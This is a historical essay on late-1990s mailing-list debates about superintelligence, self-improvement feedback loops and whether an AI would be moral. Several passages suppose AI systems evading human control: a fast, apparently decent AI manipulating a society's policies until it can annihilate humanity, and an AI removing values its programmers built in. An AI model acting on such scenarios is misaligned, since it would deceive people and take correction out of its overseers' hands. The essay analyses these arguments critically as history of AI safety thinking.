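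Bostrom blamed hardware for AI's disappointing progress in the 1970s and 1980s. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes how AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get better computers. For decades researchers had worked with about a million operations per second, because their budgets shrank as quickly as prices fell. Bostrom compared these machines to insects, and in a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he put them below cockroaches. By his figures, they were at least a hundred million times too slow to match a human. When he wrote in his conclusion that the cause of the stagnation was gone, Bostrom assumed that hardware had been the only obstacle, which doesn't follow from these figures.

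### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, mainly because of a feedback loop like Good's, in which AIs help to build better AIs. Version 1.1 has little more on this than one sentence and the observation that skills can be copied between machines. Once one AI excels in a field, later AIs can load its program and perform as well without any training, whereas each generation of people has to learn everything again.

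In the revised text, Bostrom added an argument that doesn't depend on the AI doing any research. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, the AI thinks twice as fast after 18 months, even if nobody improves its program. A few more doublings give weak superintelligence, which differs from a human mind only in speed. The doubling time stays constant, unlike in Yudkowsky's argument, where it shrinks as AIs take over the research. "Soon" therefore means years rather than days, since a sixteenfold gain takes six years at this rate and a thousandfold gain takes fifteen.

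Before he finished the paper, Bostrom had asked the list whether a fast mind is really a much smarter one. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. He then described how to make a genius out of twenty poodles. A trainer teaches them to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is enough to carry out the basic steps of a computer program. Their brains are then uploaded to an enormous computer, where they run a program for general intelligence written on a virtual tape. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock.

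The kennel as a whole could be brilliant, but none of the dogs would understand what it did. All the intelligence is in the program on the tape, and speed only makes it usable. A fast copy of an average person could do a thousand years of work in one year. That would be very useful, but the copy might still never have an idea that a better mind would have at once. Speed alone therefore doesn't establish superintelligence as the paper defines it.

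In the postscript of March 2008, Bostrom said that he had not claimed superintelligence was likely by 2033, and he put the probability below 50%. He explained that he had deliberately written that he was outlining "the case for" believing in the date, and that one could also outline a case against it. Both wordings support this. In "Predictions from Philosophy?", however, he had given a probability of more than 50% that superintelligence would arrive within 40 years, "possibly much sooner", which means by 2037 if we count from the essay's first date, April 1997. The two statements are compatible only if his probability passed 50% between 2033 and 2037. It is more likely that he had become less confident, since he remarked in 2008 that AI had still seen no major breakthrough.

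### The danger, as Bostrom first described it

In *Genius dogs* Bostrom also told the list that his paper would discuss what a superintelligence might do and whether people could control it. The finished paper has only a few sentences about this. He had written much more about it on the list a year earlier, about eleven weeks before Yudkowsky announced his first essay.

Other members were already discussing the danger. On 25 August 1996, Peter Voss (1996), in *Controlling AI*, answered David Musick, who saw no reason to think humans would stay in control of advanced AI past a certain point. Musick also doubted that present forms of life would have much of a chance against what came next. Voss replied, "I'll die trying", though he agreed that such AI was coming.

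On 30 August Bostrom asked Hanson whether he really meant that a somewhat malicious AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal. Hanson replied the same day that he did. In the worst case, he wrote, people would hunt the AI down and kill it, and if that was not enough to deter it, they might kill all its kin as well.

On 3 September Bostrom explained why this might not work. He agreed that people could deal with an AI only somewhat cleverer than a brilliant human. If it misbehaved in a laboratory, they would switch it off. If it ran a banking system, it could cause great losses but would hardly destroy everything. He was worried about a machine that thinks a million times faster than any human. Without attacking anybody, it could gradually change a society's attitudes and policies by making suggestions that each seemed reasonable, and it could appear perfectly decent throughout.

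Bostrom wrote that how far the machine could get in this way would depend on how much psychology and sociology it could discover that humans had missed. It would also depend on how close humanity already was to some disaster, such as a deadly virus from a medical experiment or growing hatred between China and the United States. He concluded that if there were only one such AI in the world and it were malicious, it probably "could annihilate humanity within decades".

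Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, did not doubt that a superintelligence would have this ability. Clemmensen thought Bostrom was too cautious, because an AI could quickly increase its own intelligence and finish the job in weeks. Hanson objected to the assumption that there would be only one AI. He expected that no AI would be far ahead of the others, so they could police each other. On 4 September Bostrom replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI might think of a radical improvement to its own design, become more intelligent and so keep increasing its lead. He said he believed this was Clemmensen's view.

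Bostrom's argument is usefully explicit about its conditions, but it has a large gap. He assumed that the AI was malicious, and the post of 3 September doesn't explain why anyone should expect malice. It also doesn't cover an AI that has nothing against people but destroys them as a side effect of pursuing another goal, like the mind in Sullivan's joke that turned the Earth into a brain to solve a card game.

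### Motivation in "Predictions from Philosophy?"

A few months later, in *Superintelligences' motivation*, posted on 28 January, Bostrom (1997) considered what a superintelligence would want. He asked the list to imagine an "autopotent" system, one that understands itself completely and can change itself in any way. If people reward this system with pleasure for solving a physics problem, and pleasure is what it ultimately wants, it has no reason to work on the problem. It can rewire itself to feel the greatest possible pleasure for as long as it likes.

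His solution was to give the system an ultimate goal outside itself. If its goal is for the physics problem to be solved, then feeling pleased, or falsely believing that it has succeeded, does not achieve that goal. This removes the temptation if the programmers can give the system exactly that goal. Bostrom didn't explain how to do this, or which goals would be safe. He warned against assuming that human psychology would carry over to superintelligences. In particular, he was suspicious of the popular idea that they would devote themselves to intellectual and spiritual pursuits.

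Bostrom used this passage again, almost word for word, in "Predictions from Philosophy?". The essay survives only in its September 1998 version, but the January 1997 posts show that this passage predates 9 April 1997, the essay's first date. One small difference between the posted and essay versions suggests that he drew on the list discussion. In the repost of 29 January, *Superintelligences' motivation*, he proposed a value against tampering with one's own "motivation centre". On 3 February, under the same title, Hanson (1997) suggested a system that prefers stability, so that it wants to do what you tell it and wants to go on wanting this, an idea Hanson traced to a book by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. In the essay, Bostrom calls his own proposal "the internal value of stability" and thanks Hanson, among others, for valuable discussions.

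Bostrom's other remarks in the essay on the dangers of superintelligence are mostly questions. Could people program it in advance with rules for being good, or would those rules conflict with the flexibility of its thinking? Could it outwit humans and get them to serve its aims, despite strict precautions? Could one superintelligence control another? He wanted philosophers to found a discipline to answer these questions. In September 1996 he had been willing to bet on whether a superintelligence could outwit humans.

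Bostrom was more definite about the dangers of nanotechnology. He warned of gray goo, as Yudkowsky had, and thought military use was an even greater threat. He also expected superhuman AI and advanced nanotechnology each to lead quickly to the other, so the arrival of either would soon bring the dangers of both.

Some of this may not have been in the essay in April 1997. At least part of the section on transhumanism must be later, because it mentions a conference from the summer of 1997 and cites "How Long Before Superintelligence?". The section on superintelligence looks older. In it Bostrom reports as news that a special-purpose machine had passed one trillion operations per second, while in version 1.1 he gives 1.5 trillion as the current record. But he could have added individual sentences, including the one with the 50% estimate, at any time until September 1998.

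### Building it without a guarantee

Version 1.1 is the earliest dated paper in which Bostrom certainly discusses both the danger to humanity and a guarantee against it. He expected people to oppose AI beyond the human level because of "the dangers to the continued existence of the human species". He called the machines "artilects" (artificial intellects), a word he took from Hugo de Garis, who was leading a project in Japan to build an artificial brain. De Garis thought the dispute might end in a great war between "cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "terras", who want to stop at the existing level of AI.

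In the revised text Bostrom removed the artilects and the war. He also changed how he described the problem of control:

| | Version 1.1, December 1997 | Revised text, October 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Superior artilects might endanger the existence of the human species | People might see superintelligence as a threat to human supremacy, and even survival |
| The means of control | "Various ways to contain that danger" | Programming the "motivation systems" of superintelligences |
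| The guarantee in the conclusion | "Perpetual obedience" to humans | They "will never harm human beings" |

The change in the last row matters most. An obedient machine would harm other people if its owner wanted it to, while a machine that never harms anyone might refuse its owner's orders. In the body of the revised text, Bostrom asks for obedience "or at least non-harmfulness". The phrase about motivation systems need not have come from an outside source, since he had been writing about the motivation of superintelligences since January 1997. He still didn't describe how to program such motivation, and called the possibility of a guarantee "a contentious topic".

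Both versions end by predicting that people will build superintelligence if they can guarantee that it is safe, and probably even if they can't. Bostrom reasoned that every step towards it offers benefits, such as profits for companies, better medicines and less boring work for consumers, and better weapons for armies. He also saw no natural point at which opponents could say that AI should go no further.

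He accepted that this might change when machines reached roughly human-level intelligence, because political opposition could become strong. He still saw two ways the work could continue without a guarantee. People might not mind if machines gradually replaced biological humans. Or so many groups might want superintelligence, out of curiosity, ideology, greed or a desire for its powers, that governments could not agree on a ban and enforce it.

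These are good reasons to think that a ban would be difficult, but they don't establish that it would fail. Bostrom's wording also gets stronger as the paper goes on. In the body of version 1.1, he says development without a guarantee "might" continue, but by the end he guesses that people will create superior intellects "anyway". The lack of a natural stopping point is also less of an obstacle than he suggests, because laws often set limits where no natural one exists, as speed limits do.

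Bostrom's case would have been stronger if he had combined it with his own feedback loop. He expected serious opposition only when AI was close to the human level, and superintelligence not long after. If he was right about both, there would be very little time for opponents to agree on a ban, or for researchers to find a guarantee if they had waited until then to look for one.

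## Runaway self-improvement in the list debate of September 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea critically, so he organised a debate in the summer of 1998. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the list on 17 August that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's concept. Thirteen had done so. Vinge was to reply in writing, followed by two weeks of open discussion on the list.

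The thirteen included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg, Sullivan, Hanson, the physicist Michael Nielsen and the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin. Hanson's introduction to the comments, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, lists everyone he asked, including the 21 who sent nothing, among them Good, Drexler, Moravec and Minsky. In the introduction he dated the open discussion to 6–20 September, but above the selected posts by Finney and colleagues he dated it to 6–19 September. The last of those posts came from Mitchell Porter in Australia, where it was already the 20th. The reprint of the comments by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) in *The Transhumanist Reader* has eight authors, including Bostrom but not Yudkowsky.

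### AI that can do research

The runaway that the participants argued about needs three premises:

1. An AI can do AI research.
2. A better AI does it faster.
3. The returns do not fall off too quickly, so each improvement makes possible another one of sufficient size.

Hardly anyone attacked the first premise, that human-level AI would come, and Max More had no doubt of it. Vinge himself made the best case against it when he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never happened. The analyst cites "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. In this future, each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount to what programs can do, and large systems keep collapsing under their own complexity.

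Vinge did not claim that this law was true. Even if it were, it would not stop the runaway once machines were doing the research. If every doubling of hardware takes the same amount of work, then after *n* doublings the machines are *n* times as able, and the next doubling takes 1/*n* of the original time. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., has no finite sum, so growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, but the doublings keep coming faster. The law is an obstacle only if it keeps machines from ever becoming good enough to do research.

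Bostrom (1998) offered a way to avoid the software problem. In *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*, on 8 September, he predicted molecular nanotechnology in the first half of the twenty-first century. People could use it to upload human minds and to build computers fast enough to run the uploads at high speed. Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. Bostrom calculated that the best human minds would live through more than two thousand subjective years in a day on such a machine.

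The arithmetic is right, as a million days is about 2,700 years. The argument doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence, because the researchers are copies of people who can already do research. Bryan Moss objected two days later that chaos seems to be important in the brain and that computers are bad at simulating chaotic systems. But an upload only has to behave as the original brain might have, and a simulation can do this without predicting exactly what that brain would have done. A more serious problem is that Bostrom replaced an unsolved problem in software with two unsolved problems in engineering.

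Hanson didn't answer the argument, saying that Vinge had disavowed it. Vinge then wrote on 16 September that he had not dismissed it, although merely faster uploads would give only weak superhumanity. Bostrom had considered weak superhumanity sufficient. Less than seven weeks after his post, he revised "How Long Before Superintelligence?" and added the argument that faster hardware alone would turn a human-level AI into a weak superintelligence. The two arguments have the same structure, so he may well have taken the added argument from the debate.

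### Faster minds and faster progress

In his written comment, Bostrom separated three claims in Vinge's work, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, and asked whether all three belonged to the definition of the Singularity. Verticality is the claim that progress becomes so fast that its curve is almost vertical. Vinge replied that it was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He again based this on the analogy from his 1993 talk, in which each faster way of running trials speeds up progress.

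Hanson considered this the central issue. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, dated 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that superhuman AI might well appear eventually and create a world that is hard for us to envision. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that this might happen within the next billion years. Vinge thought such a world was likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI, but had offered only an analogy to support this.

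Hanson took the analogy to mean that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved, which is close to the second premise. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Only the second of these counts against Vinge, since the first shows that progress can speed up for other reasons, which Vinge could accept. Finney, answering the same day, suggested a threshold below which computers make little difference. If machines had problem-solving methods as good as ours and came to have thousands or millions of times humanity's total brainpower, problem-solving ability might grow by a similar factor. Hanson replied that computing power would then double perhaps every two years, which might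 not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But he was assuming that the doubling time would stay the same after computers took over the research, which was the point in dispute.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, distinguished a slow mode of growth, limited by people's impatience to consume, from a fast mode, limited only by the world's wealth. He thought historical trends put the transition about a century and a half away. Bostrom had announced the paper to the list in June, in *Volume 2 of the JTH!* (1998), so he knew Hanson's argument before the debate.

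Eleven days after the debate ended, Hanson made a partial concession. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) reported that in a simple growth model, machines able to replace human workers could raise the steady growth rate by a factor of ten or more. At ten times a rate of 4% a year, the world economy would double about every two years, which is very fast but still steady growth rather than a runaway.

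Vinge never gave Hanson the analysis he wanted. On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He distinguished a sudden "hard takeoff" from a gradual "soft takeoff". He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems, and the second most likely was a failure to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

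Vinge expected a hard takeoff but hoped for a soft one because it would be much safer. In his reply to Sandberg, he described two states racing to build military superintelligences, each convinced that whoever was first would win for good. As the race sped up, both would take very big risks in the final hours. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

### Yudkowsky's "Singularity Analysis"

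More objected mainly to the third premise. He doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI, because humans already have human-level intelligence and their cognitive scientists had not made anyone smarter. Yudkowsky called this the best objection in the collection and wrote "Singularity Analysis" partly to answer it. The essay's page has only a copyright year, but Yudkowsky announced it to the list on 7 September in *SITE: Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998).

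Yudkowsky's answer concerned a "seed AI", an AI built to understand and improve its own design. He described its growth with three quantities: power (the computing power available to it), efficiency (how well it uses that power) and intelligence (the result of the other two). Power is roughly fixed in the short term, but a more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again.

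Whether this runs away depends on the size of each gain compared with the last. Suppose that one unit of added intelligence leads, through better code, to *g* further units. If *g* stays the same, the total gain is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + ...

which equals 1/(1 − *g*) as long as *g* is below 1. With *g* at 0.5 the AI ends up with twice the original gain, and with *g* at 0.9 it ends up with ten times. Once *g* reaches 1 there is no limit. Yudkowsky stated the condition in words. He called the point where each gain produces an equal or greater one the Transcend Point, and he called a stretch where the gains nearly vanish a bottleneck. This is much better than Good's version of the argument, because it specifies what has to be true for an explosion to happen.

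Yudkowsky then strengthened More's objection. He pointed out that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, and that a universal bottleneck could lie at that level. He conceded that his own Algernon's Law supported the objection, since it implied that evolution would already have made any simple, beneficial improvement. He answered that human brains do not improve themselves in the relevant sense. Genes produce a process that wires the brain, and the resulting intelligence never rewrites that process. The human level therefore gives no information about *g* for a mind that can edit its own design. He was right about this, but his reply only removes evidence for a bottleneck, without providing any evidence that *g* is at least 1.

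Yudkowsky based his argument on abilities that an AI could have and humans lack. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him. Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, and the computer would check a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI might also have a "codic cortex", which would perceive program code as directly as our visual cortex perceives shapes. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with all human abilities and these advantages would be well beyond human level, and a better programmer than the people who had built it.

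He expected the main bottleneck to come earlier, before the AI understood its own architecture. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules, had stalled because it could not program new domains for itself. He predicted that once an AI got past that bottleneck, its intelligence would rise sharply from below the human level and quickly pass it. He thought an AI with too little computing power might stay at the human level for years, but no more than ten.

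Hanson asked what supported these conclusions, if not analogy with other processes in which intelligence had grown. Yudkowsky answered on 8 September, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". The design existed only on paper, so nobody could check the prediction against a working system. Yudkowsky had already given the list the same reasoning in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)* (1998), a reply to More, and the quarrel with Hanson continued under similar titles for ten days.

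Hanson gave his own evidence against the third premise in his written comment. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, for example, but the value of further schooling eventually declines. For decades, computers had made engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had also become harder.

On 10 September, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, quoted Yudkowsky's claim that AI had advanced through a few big wins among many useless failures. Hanson replied that if this were so, the wins would fit on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was far from true, he argued, progress probably depended on many small insights. Yudkowsky responded with a news report about a biologist who thought that evolution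 often proceeds by large steps.

Another member, John Clark, had the better reply. Even if AI needs a billion small insights, he asked, what happens when the rate of discovering them increases astronomically? The size of the insights affects how smooth the growth is, not whether *g* is above 1. Hanson answered that he would need to hear why the rate should increase so much.

### The exchange of 18 September

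On 18 September Hanson turned to the doubling series in "Staring into the Singularity", which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. His long quotation shows that the passage existed by then, more than two and a half years before the surviving version. In the text he quoted, computers reach human level around 2035, rather than in 2021 as in the surviving version.

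Hanson asked whose computing power was supposed to shorten the doubling time. If it was all of humanity's, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without any matching change. If it was only computer researchers', their growing numbers had not shortened the doubling time in proportion either. He didn't think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

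This weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it appears to. If the number of researchers doubled every ten years while computing speed doubled every two, each doubling of speed took about 1.15 times as much work as the one before. That would lengthen his series only from four years to 4.7.

Sullivan raised a stronger objection to the series the same day. Yudkowsky had written that "constant, unenhanced minds" produced Moore's law. Sullivan replied that engineers use each chip to design the next one, so chips had been enhancing their minds all along. If the engineers' effective ability had doubled with every generation of chips, and each generation still took two years, then the work needed for each generation was doubling too, and the series would never converge. Nobody knew how much the chips helped, but Sullivan saw no reason to expect growth that was "explosive, as opposed to exponential".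 He made this point about ten years before Yudkowsky expressed his own doubts about the argument.

In his reply of 18 September, Yudkowsky wrote that he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He wanted to show that once technology can enhance intelligence, "you are no longer dealing with the _human_ progress curve", and that positive feedback speeds things up and drives them to extremes. But positive feedback does not always lead to extremes, since with *g* at 0.5 the total gain levels off at twice the original gain.

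He ended by predicting that, with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years. He thought the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With substantially less computing power he would need about ten years, so in his view humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". He said he believed in the Singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it."

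Yudkowsky's forecast assumed a Manhattan Project that he never got, so it was never tested. For the last step, he also relied on Drexler's assurance that very fast machinery was possible, and said he could assure Drexler that such machines could be programmed. These assurances left the argument as a whole unchecked. The day before, Yudkowsky had denied that he was alone in his view and named Drexler and Moravec as people who shared it. Neither had sent a comment, and Hanson complained that Drexler had never, to his knowledge, publicly defended his opinions about how fast change would be.

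### Whether people could understand posthumans

Vinge had called things after the Singularity "completely unknowable". Bostrom pointed out in his comment that if people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way. His point applies directly to Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, in which Yudkowsky professed not to know what the result would be but advised people to hurry.

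In his repost of 7 September, Finney (1998) attacked the popular analogy that we will be to posthumans (the successors of present-day humans) as insects are to us. He argued that insects do not understand anything, so their failure to understand humans proves little. He preferred to ask whether their simple model of the world works as well for humans as for everything else. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. Humans might likewise predict some posthuman behaviour at the level that matters to us.

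Finney's examples make a good case that prediction does not require full understanding. They are less reassuring about survival, because he chose insects that still exist. Humans wiped out other species even though those species also had models of the world.

Yudkowsky still held that superintelligent thought would be beyond human understanding, and he had a new reply to Sullivan, who believed that humans could in principle understand anything a computer can do. Yudkowsky argued that if a process needs a machine with at least 10¹⁸ states, a person with enough paper could simulate it step by step, but a brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses could never represent the whole. This is correct, although understanding doesn't always require representing the whole. Physicists understand a gas through its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Yudkowsky allowed for something similar when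 he wrote that he might even bet that superintelligences' behaviour towards humans would obey a few simple rules.

### Earlier statements and common sources

There is very strong evidence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky both drew on Drexler for their ideas about nanotechnology. Bostrom credited him for the sugar-cube computer, and Yudkowsky cited him as his authority for fast machinery. They did so ten days apart in the same debate, so neither needed the other to get from nanotechnology to very fast minds.

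It is less clear whether Bostrom took his point about uploads from Hanson. In "If Uploads Come First", published in *Extropy* in 1994, Hanson described uploads that can copy themselves so cheaply that their numbers soar and their wages collapse. In August 1998 Bostrom told the list that uploads could reproduce extremely quickly, so resources might become scarce unless something limited their reproduction. Bostrom was following Hanson's work on growth, but he named no source in this passage, and the step from cheap copying to scarcity is short enough that he could have made it himself. The evidence shows only that Hanson stated the idea four years earlier.

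Yudkowsky also stated part of the simulation argument before Bostrom did. "Singularity Analysis" lists sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world as it is, or have little to do with it. One is that our world is a computer simulation, which its makers might end rather than permit a Singularity. Yudkowsky added that there would be many simulations for each simulator, which raises the probability that a randomly chosen mind is in one. Bostrom later based his simulation argument on this kind of counting. Yudkowsky gave the point one sentence and did not develop it, and nothing in the debate shows that Bostrom took it from him.

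List members must have known Bostrom's "singleton thesis" by 19 September 1998, because Porter mentioned it in the joke post that closes Hanson's selection. Porter claimed to have settled the open questions by flipping a coin and to have found, among other things, that the thesis was correct. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is a world order with one independent agent at the highest level. Sandberg's comment discussed a similar idea, "dominant technologies" that would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He doubted that AI or nanotechnology would be one, since rival groups would be close behind.

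The idea of an organisation for building superintelligence had also appeared on the list before Yudkowsky proposed one. On 8 September, almost two years before the Singularity Institute existed, den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, quoted an exchange about acquiring wealth "by any effective means" to set up a research facility for superintelligence. The earlier date doesn't establish that this message influenced Yudkowsky, but he very probably read it, since he had started the thread with a message about *True Names*.

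## Whether a superintelligence would be moral

In September 1998 list members argued mostly about how fast an AI could improve itself, and much less about what it would want afterwards. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed what it would want in December 1998 and again in February and March 1999. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it, so programmers should not impose goals on it. Bostrom thought it might know what is right and not care, so programmers should give it good values from the start.

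### The goal system in "Coding a Transhuman AI"

Yudkowsky based his side of the argument on a technical design. On 7 September 1998 he announced a temporary version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long text on how to build a seed AI. He called the text about half complete. Its sections included "Interim Goal Systems" and "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". He later rewrote it, and by September 2000 he was referring readers to version 2.2.

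The 1998 design was supposed to let a mind with no goals at all acquire one. On 24 February 1999 Yudkowsky explained the steps to Bostrom:

1. The AI considers two possibilities: either at least one goal has some value, or all goals have zero value. It doesn't know how probable each is.
2. If all goals have zero value, every choice is as good as every other, so this possibility can't favour any of them.
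3. The AI can therefore act as if some goal G has value, although it doesn't know what G is.
4. It uses its knowledge of the world to connect G with things it can do. For example, if thinking about a goal generally helps to achieve it, the AI has a reason to think about G.

The reasoning up to the third step is correct. Let *p* be the probability that some goal has value, and *v*(*a*) the expected value of an action *a* if one does. The expected value of *a* is then

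*p* × *v*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *v*(*a*)

As long as *p* is above zero, its size doesn't affect which action is best. An AI that thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that anything matters should make the same choice as if it were certain that something does.

But the formula doesn't specify *v*(*a*). If the AI knows nothing about G, it has no reason to expect any action, including thinking about G, to serve G better than another. It needs some prior belief about what is valuable. Yudkowsky had such beliefs, having written the day before that joy is more likely to be good than pain, and that higher intelligence is more likely to lead to the best future.

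He called goals that an AI works out in this way "Interim" and goals that programmers impose on it "Arbitrary". The Prime Directive, in the wording that Yudkowsky discussed with Broderick on 12 September, ruled out Arbitrary goals: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that it would be suicidal to take this difficulty as permission to put in any rules one liked.

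Two days later another member, Michael Lorrey, suggested telling the AI to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest. Yudkowsky answered that this rule was a "coercion" unless the AI could think of it on its own, using pure logic alone. This test is stricter than he seems to have noticed, because pure logic doesn't establish that joy is more probably good than pain either. The AI would have to reach that belief through its own experience, and it may not feel joy or pain.

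In "Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky explained why he expected imposed goals to fail even if programmers ignored his advice. An AI that keeps redesigning itself will repeatedly re-examine its goals. It can reconstruct a goal that has reasons behind it, but if an imposed goal drops out at any stage, nothing brings it back. He gave an 85% chance that there is a point at which the logical goals are certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design. This argument depends on his claim that "questions of morality are questions of truth". If there is no truth about what to want, no goal has the kind of reasons behind it that he expected to prevail.

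He also did not conclude that people would be safe. He thought their fate depended on whether superintelligences still needed atoms for anything, whether they considered humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all these questions, and said the arguments changed every month.

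### Yudkowsky's assumptions and Bostrom's objections

The December exchange began in a thread about whether individuals would survive the Singularity. On 2 December Yudkowsky (1998) told Paul Hughes that he had derived his highest goal, the Singularity, from a short chain of logic, because he didn't trust the goals evolution had given him. He wrote that somebody who puts survival first is "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings".

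He also gave a better reason to hurry than he had in 1996. As technology advances, it takes fewer resources either to bring about the Singularity or to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology could do either. He argued that slowing down would remove none of these dangers and would give people more time to blow up the world with the weapons they already had.

The next day he set out the argument in full. It was the same reasoning that he had given his AI, with superintelligence as the way to discover the unknown goal. It needed four assumptions:

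- Questions of morality have real answers, which are unique and independent of the observer. He labelled this LA1, for "logical assumption".
- "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." He labelled this RA1, for "rational assumption".
- Superintelligence is the best way to find the answers.
- A superintelligence will try to find the correct goals and will act on them.

Other members attacked LA1 first. Alejandro Dubrovsky pointed out that the right answer might differ between observers and that a person could still be wrong about it. On 4 December Yudkowsky (1998) accepted this and suggested that he should have said "opinion-independent". Finney asked what could single out one moral system, when there are infinitely many possible algorithms for ranking actions. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know whether objective morality existed, but that he had the same difficulty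 with objective reality. By 11 January he no longer hedged. He listed the objectivity of morality as the first rule of his philosophy, "Externalism", and saw no fundamental difference between asking for the mass of a particle and asking what to do now.

Bostrom did not deny that there are moral facts, but on 4 December he argued that they might depend on human concerns, because "moral" and "good" are words in a human language. He wrote that it would not matter if our desire to survive were an arbitrary result of evolution, since one could also call the laws of physics arbitrary and they would be no less real.

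Yudkowsky replied the same day with a parody in which someone defends the flat Earth by arguing that "real" and "true" are also human words. The parody shows that a universal opinion can be false, but it doesn't address Bostrom's point about meaning. Whether a mushroom is edible is a fact that people can get wrong, but it is still a fact about human bodies. If "good" works similarly, a superintelligence could not discover a morality that had nothing to do with humans.

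Bostrom's main target was RA1. He saw no reason why people could not debate morality rationally if one of them already knew the answer, since people often do this on other subjects. He also thought RA1 was false, since probably everyone on the list knew that torturing innocent people for a small amount of fun is wrong, and they could write down many other moral statements they all agreed on.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know this. He put the probability that such torture is "not right" at 90% or more, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. But he conceded that his argument depended on RA1. He wrote that "my logic goes out the window" if somebody received a message from space containing the meaning of life.

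Bostrom replied that knowing something does not require complete certainty, and that his objection worked just as well with probabilities. On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) took this to mean that they basically agreed. They did not, because Bostrom had concluded from his objection that if it probably matters that people now alive survive the Singularity, it might be right to postpone it for a year to improve their chances.

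As an invented example, suppose people have a 50% chance of surviving the Singularity if it happens now. A year of preparation would raise this to 60%, but would add a 1% risk that humanity destroys itself first. Waiting would raise the overall chance of survival from 50% to 59.4%, so anyone who gives survival much weight should wait. Someone who cares only that the Singularity happens should not wait, because waiting lowers its chance from 100% to 99%.

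Yudkowsky said that for him the decision would depend on how the delay affected the chance of a Singularity. He did not morally care when it happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry only because he thought humanity was more likely to wipe itself out the longer it took. That is a factual claim about risk, and Bostrom pointed out in his next message that whether it was true could depend on the circumstances.

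### Knowing what is right and doing it

Yudkowsky had another reason for not weighing survival against speed. On 4 December he wrote that if letting people survive really was moral, superintelligences would reach that conclusion too and act on it. If morality did not bind them, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying, which could leave nobody to learn from the result if it failed.

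In a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, Bostrom wrote, "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." He noted that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he did not see why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He was prepared to agree that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but he considered whether it would be motivated to act on this a different question. He therefore wanted to build strong moral drives into superintelligences and link those drives to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

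Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong, or if the AI's own sense of right and wrong conflicted with the values they had built in. The AI might try to remove the source of such a conflict. He also asked Bostrom to define "human". He imagined that an AI with an overly rigid definition might keep people alive for ever and forbid them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom, while they screamed endlessly. He wanted the AI to look for correct answers rather than be given a particular set of them.

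He argued more generally that as the AI improved itself, errors in its original values would either cancel out, so that it made the correct moral choices, or amplify, resulting in insanity. This leaves out the possibility that an error stays as it is, which one would expect of an AI that protects its goals. Such an error could be disastrous without growing.

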